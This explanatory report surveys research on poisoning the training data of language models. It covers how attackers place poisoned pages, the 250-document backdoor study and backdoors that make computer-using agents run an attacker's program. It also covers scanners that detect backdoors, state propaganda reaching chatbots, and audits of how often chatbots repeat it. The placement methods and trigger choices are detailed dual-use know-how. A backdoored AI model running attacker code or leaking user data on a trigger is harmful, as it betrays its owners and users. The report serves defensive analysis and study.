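A developer first *pretrains* a language model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. If a few hundred documents contain a rare phrase that is always followed by nonsense, the model has to learn to expect nonsense after the phrase to predict them well. Hardly any other document contains the phrase, so the rest of the data does little to correct this, and ordinary tests don't reveal it. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to make it a useful assistant.

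An attack can fail at any of four steps. The attacker has to place material where the developer will collect it, but a website may delete it or the developer's crawler may never visit the page. The material has to pass filters that discard most web text. Enough of it has to remain in the training data for the model to learn the behaviour, and the behaviour has to last through post-training. A backdoor also works only if its trigger appears while the owner is using the model.

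### Placing the material

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply get poisoned data into a training set. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The researchers swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset, leaving the captions unchanged, and a model trained on it mislabelled a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

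Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, because AI developers use periodic snapshots of the site. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot reached the article would stay in the snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues checked two of the image datasets and found no sign that anyone had already bought lapsed addresses to poison them. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and the maintainers of six added checks that compare each downloaded picture with a digital fingerprint of the original. Three datasets released after the paper still had no fingerprints.

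The second step is harder for an attacker to control. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in training data. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed one developer's published filters:

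0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker trying pages at random would need about 190,000 to get 250 into the data. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, which a state that already runs automated propaganda accounts could easily manage. The real numbers are probably higher, because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments in archived pages, where no moderator or spam filter could block them. They also found that poisoned advertisements would never reach the data, because the usual crawlers don't load them.

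### The 250-document study

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

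The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

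The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, while text without the trigger stayed normal.

For the largest model, the poisoned share was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

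13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion tokens in all

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's data, a share more than 20 times as large, but worked no better. One likely reason is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

The pattern held in smaller tests with other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning of a finished chat model, made it comply with harmful requests. This second backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

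A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is poorly suited to a covert operation, because the analyst notices it at once. At best, a rival could make an assistant useless whenever it retrieves a document containing the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, or whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a behavior as complex as leaking data.

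### What survives post-training

Only some planted behaviours survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models as chatbots. Three behaviours survived: producing gibberish on a trigger, repeating a private prompt on a trigger, and favouring one product or false fact over its alternative. A fourth, complying with harmful requests on a trigger, did not. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001 percent of the data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. That is only 2.4 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues used, so their gibberish backdoor might well have survived chatbot training too.

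The most serious extension came in October 2026, when Hu, Hu and colleagues published *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agents issue a command to download and run whatever program the attacker had put online. The attacker can replace that program at any time, which changes what the backdoor does without changing the model.

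In the main test, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests. If attempts were independent, an agent that issued the command only 8 percent of the time would score about 93 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent nearly always obeyed, but an attacker may need only one success.

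A trigger that already appears on the target's machines, such as a name, is especially useful to an outsider, who doesn't have to deliver it. By analogy, a rival could choose the name of a ministry or a military command. The backdoor worked equally well on file paths that were absent from the poisoned documents. A rare trigger phrase hidden in other material worked for only 10.5 percent of requests. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on ordinary tests.

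| Study | Planted behaviour | Largest model (parameters) | Poisoned tokens | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Gibberish on a trigger | 7 billion | About 1 million | Persisted |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish on a trigger | 13 billion | 420,000 | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one company over its competitor | 1.3 billion | About 52 million | Shift in preference fell from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points |
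| Hu and colleagues, company name as trigger | Running an attacker's program | 4 billion | 100 million | 92.7% of requests, within 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, rare phrase as trigger | Running an attacker's program | 4 billion | 500,000 | 1.4% of requests, within 32 attempts |

The last two rows show that harmful actions can survive post-training, but not that an attacker can plant them with little poison. The stronger result took about 240 times as much poison as the gibberish study. The weaker one comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues didn't try the company name with so little poison.

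The studies also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded for 13.1 percent of requests in their smallest model and 92.7 percent in their largest, but Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more of the planted preference in post-training than their smaller ones did. This may be because the planted behaviours were different, since ordinary conversations can weaken a general preference but rarely affect a response to one unusual trigger. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend is a reliable guide to them.

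A rival might settle for making a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the damage, Δ, follows Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to each model. The measured values of a weren't whole numbers, and changed with model size and length of training. If the model's error varied smoothly with ε, a would be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The poisoned shares were larger than those in the backdoor studies. General damage also shows up in a developer's ordinary tests, unlike a backdoor.

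### Finding and removing a backdoor

An owner who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned training data. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, collects 510 outputs, and picks out strings that recur. It then tests each string by adding it to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output unusually predictable, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

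The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can work. However, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the trigger of a backdoored Llama 2 model, but none of them set off the backdoor.

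Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner raised few false alarms in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. But the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft also assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, and hasn't tried the scanner on models that handle images. The scanner is therefore least proven on the backdoors a military would most need to detect, such as one that leaves one country's bridging units out of a summary, which has no fixed response, or one in a targeting model, which reads images.

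Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. This is probably the best defence against their attack. It wouldn't catch an agent leaving something out of a summary, because that involves no suspicious command.

Removing backdoors is less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, but a 2024 study by Hubinger and others at Anthropic found that safety training failed to remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports suppressing a backdoor by removing some of a model's internal features, but the researchers already knew the trigger, and the features that detected it didn't always control the model's response.

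### Was it right to publish the 250-document study?

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their paper might encourage attacks, and withheld their code and data. Anthropic gives three reasons for publishing anyway. First, it calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. Second, it doesn't want defenders to be surprised by an attack they had thought impossible. Third, it argues that attackers learn little of use, because their main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data rather than the number they need.

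The first reason holds only for a defender who can inspect both. A developer can search its training data, but if it doesn't know the trigger, it has to find 420,000 poisoned tokens among 260 billion. A defence ministry that downloads an open-weight model may get no training data to search. Filtering the data also doesn't fix models that have already learned from the poison.

The third reason was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Graf and colleagues have since estimated how much planted text gets through to training data, and used the figure of 250 poisoned documents to calculate how many web pages an attacker would need. Their calculation makes the attack look easier than it is, because the comments in their study averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Gibberish is also fairly easy to remove before training. Some developers have a model rewrite their training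 text, and in Graf and colleagues' tests this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of planted false claims.

Some evidence supports the second reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues cited the study when they presented their scanner four months later, and Graf and colleagues proposed stripping comments from web pages or comparing snapshots of a page over time. These prototypes and proposals don't show that any major developer has changed how it screens data.

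The case for publishing this study still looks sound. A state could already use a language model to write hundreds of millions of tokens of poison, so the low number mattered more to small groups than to intelligence services. Defenders learned that they could not rely on the quantity of clean data to protect them. Withholding the code probably made little difference, because Zhang and colleagues had announced a year earlier that they would release code for all four of their attacks, and Hu and colleagues released theirs in 2026.

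### Models trained on closed military data

A model that a military fine-tunes on its own closed data still inherits whatever the base model learned from the web. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor could survive the fine-tuning, but they didn't use anything like a military's data. A rival would have to plant poisoned text before the developer collected it, perhaps years before a war, and guess which base model the military would choose. The rival would also need a trigger that appears in classified material, and might never learn whether the attack had worked.

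To poison the closed data, the rival has to reach someone who supplies it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less. The attacker may need to alter very little data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), altering 2 percent of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90 in a dataset of 24,500, made a backdoor work on more than 90 percent of triggered prompts. The next stage of training, on clean examples of preferred answers, switched the backdoor off. An owner may therefore be safer getting each stage's data from a different supplier, because a spy would then have to infiltrate more than one.

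Some closed datasets also began as open ones. Conti, the Army lawyer who proposed poisoning China's military AI, warns in his Lieber Institute article that the United States is also vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He suggests corrupted data could make American systems misread terrain, misidentify friendly forces or give critical supplies too low a priority. A dishonest supplier has even more freedom if it trains the model rather than just providing data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that uses its tools to leak a user's information.

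A rival can also influence a sensor feed without infiltrating anyone, since it decides what its own forces look like. Carlini and colleagues' experiment changed only the pictures and kept captions written before the swap. A military's labellers, however, describe the picture in front of them, so the rival would have to make correctly labelled pictures misleading. For example, it could put the same unusual marking on its supply trucks for months, so that a model learns to treat the marking as a sign of a truck, and then paint it on missile launchers. The model's owner would have to collect pictures of the marked trucks and retrain on them, and the marking would have to be large enough to see from the air. None of these poisoning studies tested such a scheme. The owner could weaken it by also training on pictures of the same trucks from before the markings appeared.

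## Are states already shaping what language models say, and did research teach them how?

States already shape some of what language models say, mostly through ordinary state media that the models learn from or look up. Russian operators have also written plans to influence chatbots on purpose. Nobody has shown that they learned how to do this from research on data poisoning, and their known methods look much more like search-engine marketing.

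An operator may intend to influence a model, its material may enter the model's training data, and the model's answers may change. Each can happen without the others, though public debate often treats them as one. A state can publish a million pages aimed at chatbots that no developer ever collects. In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, presumably for human readers, and a large open-weight model could later reproduce it almost word for word.

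### What the operators intended

The best evidence of intent is a set of 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes a plan called Project 2026 to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would influence both people and chatbots. According to a January planning document on Germany, the project had already created 200,000 web pages. The document sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms.

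It isn't clear what the agency meant by "train", since it can't train another company's model in the technical sense. It may have hoped to get the articles into training data, or to have chatbots find and cite them. It may even have meant pasting them into chatbot conversations, which usually wouldn't affect the answers other users get.

The agency proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, whose editors would see which pages attracted the most readers and insert their own stories there. It expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so human readers were still part of the plan. Baker and Bengani found three sites of this kind. The sites' internet provider suspended them two days after the June 2026 election, which Prime Minister Pashinyan won easily even though Russian operators had targeted him with false stories.

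The files are probably genuine. Historical internet records confirm that the 42 websites in the leaked screenshots existed, and almost all of them used the same Russian address. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* traces the leak to a communications platform that Kremlin and agency staff shared.

The agency's claims of success are less reliable, because it has to impress the officials who oversee it. It credited one false story about President Zelensky with 86 million views, 10 million of which came from 19 of its own contractors. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation based on hacked correspondence, concludes that the agency's foreign operations have failed more often than succeeded.

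Researchers have had to infer the intent behind the *Pravda network*, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-government blogs in many languages. The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found that the network published about three million articles a year and had almost no readers. According to Riddle, the nonprofit concluded that the network's main purpose was to feed propaganda to AI systems. This is plausible, but the websites might also have failed to attract readers and still earn their operators money.

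Israel, like Russia, has reportedly tried to influence what chatbots say. 404 Media's *Israel is running a synthetic think tank to influence AI search results* cites US foreign-agent filings and an April 2026 invoice for $900,000 from an advertising agency working for Israel. The filings describe the material as factual and meant to educate the American public. Unlike the Russian operators, the people doing this work registered it with the US government.

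### What gets into the training data

In April 2026, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, which looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. One monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so all 40,000 articles would make up about 0.002 percent of it.

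Developers filter Common Crawl's archive before training, so DFRLab also tested a model, Llama 3.1 405B, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it continued the text word for word. It did for RT's article on biological laboratories, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023, but not for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

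DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The evidence supports this for some state media, but not for the Pravda network. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

Ordinary state media is present on a much larger scale. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from web data that developers use for training. They labelled each outlet as independent, like the BBC, or government-controlled, like RT. Among English state-media pages, the controlled share rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. This looks like a flood of propaganda, but state media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages:

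2013: 0.36% × 0.39 ≈ 0.14%

2025: 0.19% × 0.93 ≈ 0.18%

Government-controlled outlets therefore make up only slightly more of the English data than they did in 2013. Their share has risen sharply since 2024, mainly because other publishers blocked web crawlers. The "government-controlled" label covers Voice of America, which the underlying database reclassified in 2025, so an outlet with this label isn't necessarily hostile or unreliable.

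State media makes up far more of the data in some smaller languages, reaching 7.8 percent of pages in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. Only 0.2 percent of Chinese pages came from state-media websites, but that count misses copies on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the text itself and found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in one open training dataset shared long passages with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted through an official app. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

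Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official Chinese websites would miss most of this text. Since 12 percent of 1.64 percent is about 0.2 percent, copying could explain the whole difference between the two studies, although they used different datasets.

### Whether training on state media changes a model

Waight and colleagues also tested whether this material affects models' answers. They gave a Llama 2 model extra training on government-scripted articles, followed by ordinary English-language post-training. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes and the retrained one answered no. Training on other state-controlled news about similar events had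 a weaker effect.

The experiment probably overstates what the same number of articles would do to a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, and the researchers added the articles in a concentrated batch, whereas a developer would mix them into trillions of words. But the commercial models they tested also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models questioned in the local language gave more favourable answers about governments that controlled the media more tightly.

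That pattern could have other causes, such as patriotic writing that no government directed. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results together. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. The researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its articles to persuade people, and language models also learned from them.

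### Why one audit finds 5 percent and another 70

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33 percent of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to a deliberate strategy. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, then asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Eight percent linked to a Pravda site, mostly without endorsing the claim.

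They attribute these results to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from ten questions about narrow claims. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims contained a Pravda link.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. But the choice of questions can't explain the whole difference. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and the chatbots gave 160 answers to those five. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among them, the rate would have been 13 percent, far below NewsGuard's 33 percent. The rest of the gap must come from scoring, the particular chatbots, or changes to them between the tests.

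Data voids and deliberate grooming can also occur together. An operator can fill an existing void, or create one by inventing an event that no reliable newspaper would report because it didn't happen. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void, but their results are still good evidence that the Pravda network hadn't changed what these chatbots said about well-covered subjects.

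*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large using only questions that targeted data voids. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims and repeated the claim in about 70 percent of them. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Mistral once answered that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Both answers count as repeating the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in roughly 20 percent of its answers, and Mistral did so in roughly 34 percent.

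An invented chatbot shows how much the mix of questions matters. If it repeats false claims on 70 percent of questions about voids and 1 percent of other questions, an audit made up entirely of voids gives it a score of 70 percent. An audit with 5 percent voids gives the same chatbot a score of about 4 percent:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 4%

Neither score shows how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because that depends on how often they ask about voids.

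The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested 300 answers about the war in Ukraine for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. A neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, while a hostile version asked for examples of Ukraine "forcibly grabbing men off the street". Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions and 24 percent of answers to hostile ones.

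The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found that language also had a strong effect. The study, from NATO's strategic communications centre, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), the researchers asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks. In Russian, 34.6 percent of answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, and 17.8 percent cited at least one that such a state owned directly.

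Grooming doesn't explain these citations well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile sources, while most were openly Russian state media and institutions. Citations of hostile sources didn't increase before the election, as they probably would have if a campaign had targeted it. The sources also appeared most often in answers about well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain them either. The assistants seem to have favoured sources in the language of the question, and the Russian state publishes a great deal in Russian. The answers were generally factual, although the assistants seldom mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

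*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) found similar evidence from real users. When people asked questions in their country's own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
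|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda-network claims | Repeating the claim, sometimes while flagging it | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 11% if neutral, 24% if hostile |
| GDI, October 2026 | False or contested claims in known voids | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70–71% |
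| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian politics and the election | Citing a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

A new falsehood can also reach chatbots too quickly for training to be involved. On 20 October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused a candidate for the US Senate of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated some of its claims by 2 November. The tools almost certainly found the story by searching the web.

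### Campaigns and papers in order

If poisoning research had inspired these campaigns, we would expect operators to have changed their methods after the important papers appeared. The timeline also includes *generative engine optimisation*, a marketing technique of designing web pages so that AI systems are more likely to cite them. Carragher cites a 2024 paper on it by Aggarwal and others.

| Date | Campaigns and state media | Research |
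|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Gu and colleagues plant a backdoor in a model that reads road signs |
| 2023 | RT publishes its article on laboratories; the English-language Pravda site starts to grow | Carlini and colleagues show how to poison web-scale datasets cheaply |
| 2024 | Viginum exposes the Pravda network; Common Crawl begins to archive far more of it | Aggarwal and others publish on generative engine optimisation; Zhang, Rando and colleagues test whether poison survives chatbot training |
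| February–March 2025 | | The American Sunlight Project describes LLM grooming; NewsGuard publishes its audit |
| October 2025 | | Souly and colleagues publish the 250-document study |
| January 2026 | The German plan claims 200,000 pages; copies of Wikipedia about Armenia appear | |
| April 2026 | The Social Design Agency proposes its Armenian reference site | DFRLab reports on Common Crawl |
| October 2026 | | Hu and colleagues plant a backdoor that runs an attacker's program |

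The Pravda network was already publishing in bulk before the best-known papers on poisoning language models. The German plan came three months after the 250-document study, but creating 200,000 pages probably took longer than that. Research on poisoning in general is much older than any of these campaigns, so someone at the Social Design Agency could still have read some of it.

### What the operators seem to have learned from

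The campaigns' methods are more informative than their dates. An operator who had studied Carlini and colleagues might buy expired web addresses that appear in image datasets, or edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. One who wanted a backdoor would plant documents containing a trigger. Baker and Bengani report none of these techniques from the leaked files. They describe search-engine targets, popular pages with inserted links, and websites that repeat one another's stories.

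The Pravda network's 200,000 pages make sense as an attempt to dominate search results. Someone who wanted to plant a backdoor, and had read that 250 documents can do it, would have little reason to build so many. The network also follows ordinary search practice by giving crawlers a list of its pages, which makes them easier to collect.

At least one operation missed the basic step of making its articles readable to Common Crawl's software. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media, built websites whose articles load only after a browser runs a program. Common Crawl's software doesn't run such programs, and DFRLab found that it had saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and Llama could reproduce one from Chinese state television almost word for word. Glassbridge may never have been trying to reach language models, and its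 limited success with them seems to have been accidental.

Fake think tanks also predate chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, which operators in Russia were promoting on social media. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. Such a site could easily mislead a chatbot searching for an expert source, but OpenAI doesn't report that this was the site's purpose.

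Operators may have learned more from reports about their own campaigns than from technical papers. Lyndell describes a folder that the Social Design Agency compiled for the Presidential Administration. It held coverage of the agency's fake stories, including attempts to debunk them. A headline that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in a third of answers would fit well in such a folder. Alyukov and colleagues warn that people running Kremlin campaigns exaggerate the campaigns' influence to justify their budgets, and an alarming audit could help them do this. This is a guess about incentives, since neither investigation reports that NewsGuard's audit led to more funding.

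Military writers are the exception. The PLA researchers' 2024 list of attacks borrows from the research literature, but nobody has linked it to an operation.

### Bulk propaganda and backdoors

Bulk propaganda has to compete with the rest of a model's training data. If that data contains a million accurate documents about the start of a war and an operator adds 40,000 false ones, the false ones would make up about 4 percent of the total, and the model would probably still learn the accurate version. A backdoor with a rare trigger phrase faces almost no such competition, because few other documents contain the phrase.

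DFRLab cites the 250-document study as a reason to worry about Pravda articles in training data, but the comparison is misleading because the documents in that study planted a response to a rare trigger and didn't change what models said about a familiar subject. Graf and colleagues tried to plant a general preference, which is closer to propaganda, but post-training removed most of the effect.

Bulk propaganda and backdoors would also serve different purposes in a counter-AI operation. Propaganda affects everyone who asks about the subject, so outsiders can discover it by asking the same questions, whereas a backdoor can stay hidden until one owner's system encounters the trigger. None of the campaigns described here shows any sign of a backdoor, although a well-made one would be much harder to find than a network of fake websites.

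A data void lies somewhere in between. The name of a small village works somewhat like a trigger, because nearly every page that mentions a supposed battle there may come from one government. Intelligence analysts ask about obscure villages, units and bridges far more often than ordinary users do, and they may search in the local language. An assistant that reads the open web for them could therefore be more exposed to false reports than audits of ordinary questions suggest. A rival could exploit this without knowing any machine learning, by publishing false reports about a place that journalists can't reach.

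Li and colleagues tested a related problem with 720 questions about disputed territories. When older models could search only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when they retrieved the English-language articles that governments publish for foreigners. When the models could search every claimant's media, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia less often.

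Blocking known propaganda sites seems to help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose searches returned those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed, though the test was too small to prove that blocking has no effect. Other websites may have carried the same claims, just as most copies of Chinese state articles are on unofficial sites. An assistant's owner could protect users better by having it report whether separate sources confirm a claim, as Claude did when it noted that every report of Volnoye's capture came from Russian state media.

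## Could one country keep this knowledge from its rivals?

One country probably could not keep general methods of attack from its rivals. Chinese organisations publish more of this research than American ones, and AI agents can now build stronger attacks from published ones with little human help. A country has a better chance of hiding findings about its own systems, and may sometimes delay a rival by a few months.

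### Who publishes the research

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counts English-language articles on adversarial machine learning, the academic name for research on attacking and protecting AI models. It finds that China leads in this field, but that the United States leads in AI safety as a whole, a much broader category.

| English-language articles, 2019–2024 | China | United States |
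|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning, all articles | 8,984 (27%) | 6,064 (18%) |
| Growth over the period | 105% | −9% |
| Citations per article | 25.9 | 43.3 |
| Adversarial machine learning, most-cited tenth | 1,084 (32%) | 854 (26%) |
| AI safety, all articles | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) |
| AI safety, most-cited tenth | 916 (16%) | 1,643 (30%) |

Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most, with 545, and Tsinghua University has 384. Among companies, the American and Chinese counts are closer, with 140 articles from Microsoft, 128 from Tencent and 125 from Alibaba.

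Volume isn't quality, and other researchers cite the average American article far more often. American articles even collected more citations in total:

China: 8,984 × 25.9 ≈ 233,000

United States: 6,064 × 43.3 ≈ 263,000

Almost all of the American advantage in citations comes from the most-cited tenth of articles, where American articles average 226 citations and Chinese ones 129. Among the rest, American articles average about 13 and Chinese ones about 12. American researchers seem to write more of the papers that other researchers build on. But citations measure influence on other researchers, and an army might gain more from a rarely cited report on fooling one type of radar.

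These figures are rough. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts if it has an English title or abstract, and Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language publications hard to get, so the figures probably understate China's output. A joint article by Chinese and American authors counts once for each country. ETO also relies partly on statistical models to sort articles by topic, and its results can shift. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* attributed 30 percent of about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 to American organisations, or roughly 13,500. The newer count, for 2019 to 2024, is 11,829, even though American output was growing. ETO presumably changed its data or its sorting between the two counts.

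The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023) avoids double counting by dividing the credit for each paper among its authors. By this count, China has 30.9 percent of the most-cited papers on adversarial AI from 2018 to 2022, and the United States has 25.1 percent. These shares are close to ETO's 32 and 26 percent, so joint papers don't explain China's lead. The United States, Britain and Australia together have 33.7 percent, slightly more than China.

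Neither dataset shows which country is better at attacking AI. ETO warns that military and commercial researchers may never publish their work. ASPI's 2026 update puts China first in 69 of 74 technologies, but ASPI treats its counts as a sign of future strength, not current capability.

### The argument that restriction is futile

People who call unilateral restriction futile argue that it would keep little from China, because Chinese researchers produce the same knowledge and the tools are already public. If so, restriction would mainly slow the restricting country's own defenders.

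ETO's figures support the first part of this argument. If every article with an American author disappeared, 82 percent of the literature and 74 percent of the most-cited tenth would remain. But some of the remaining articles build on American ones, so a Chinese researcher would lose more than these percentages suggest.

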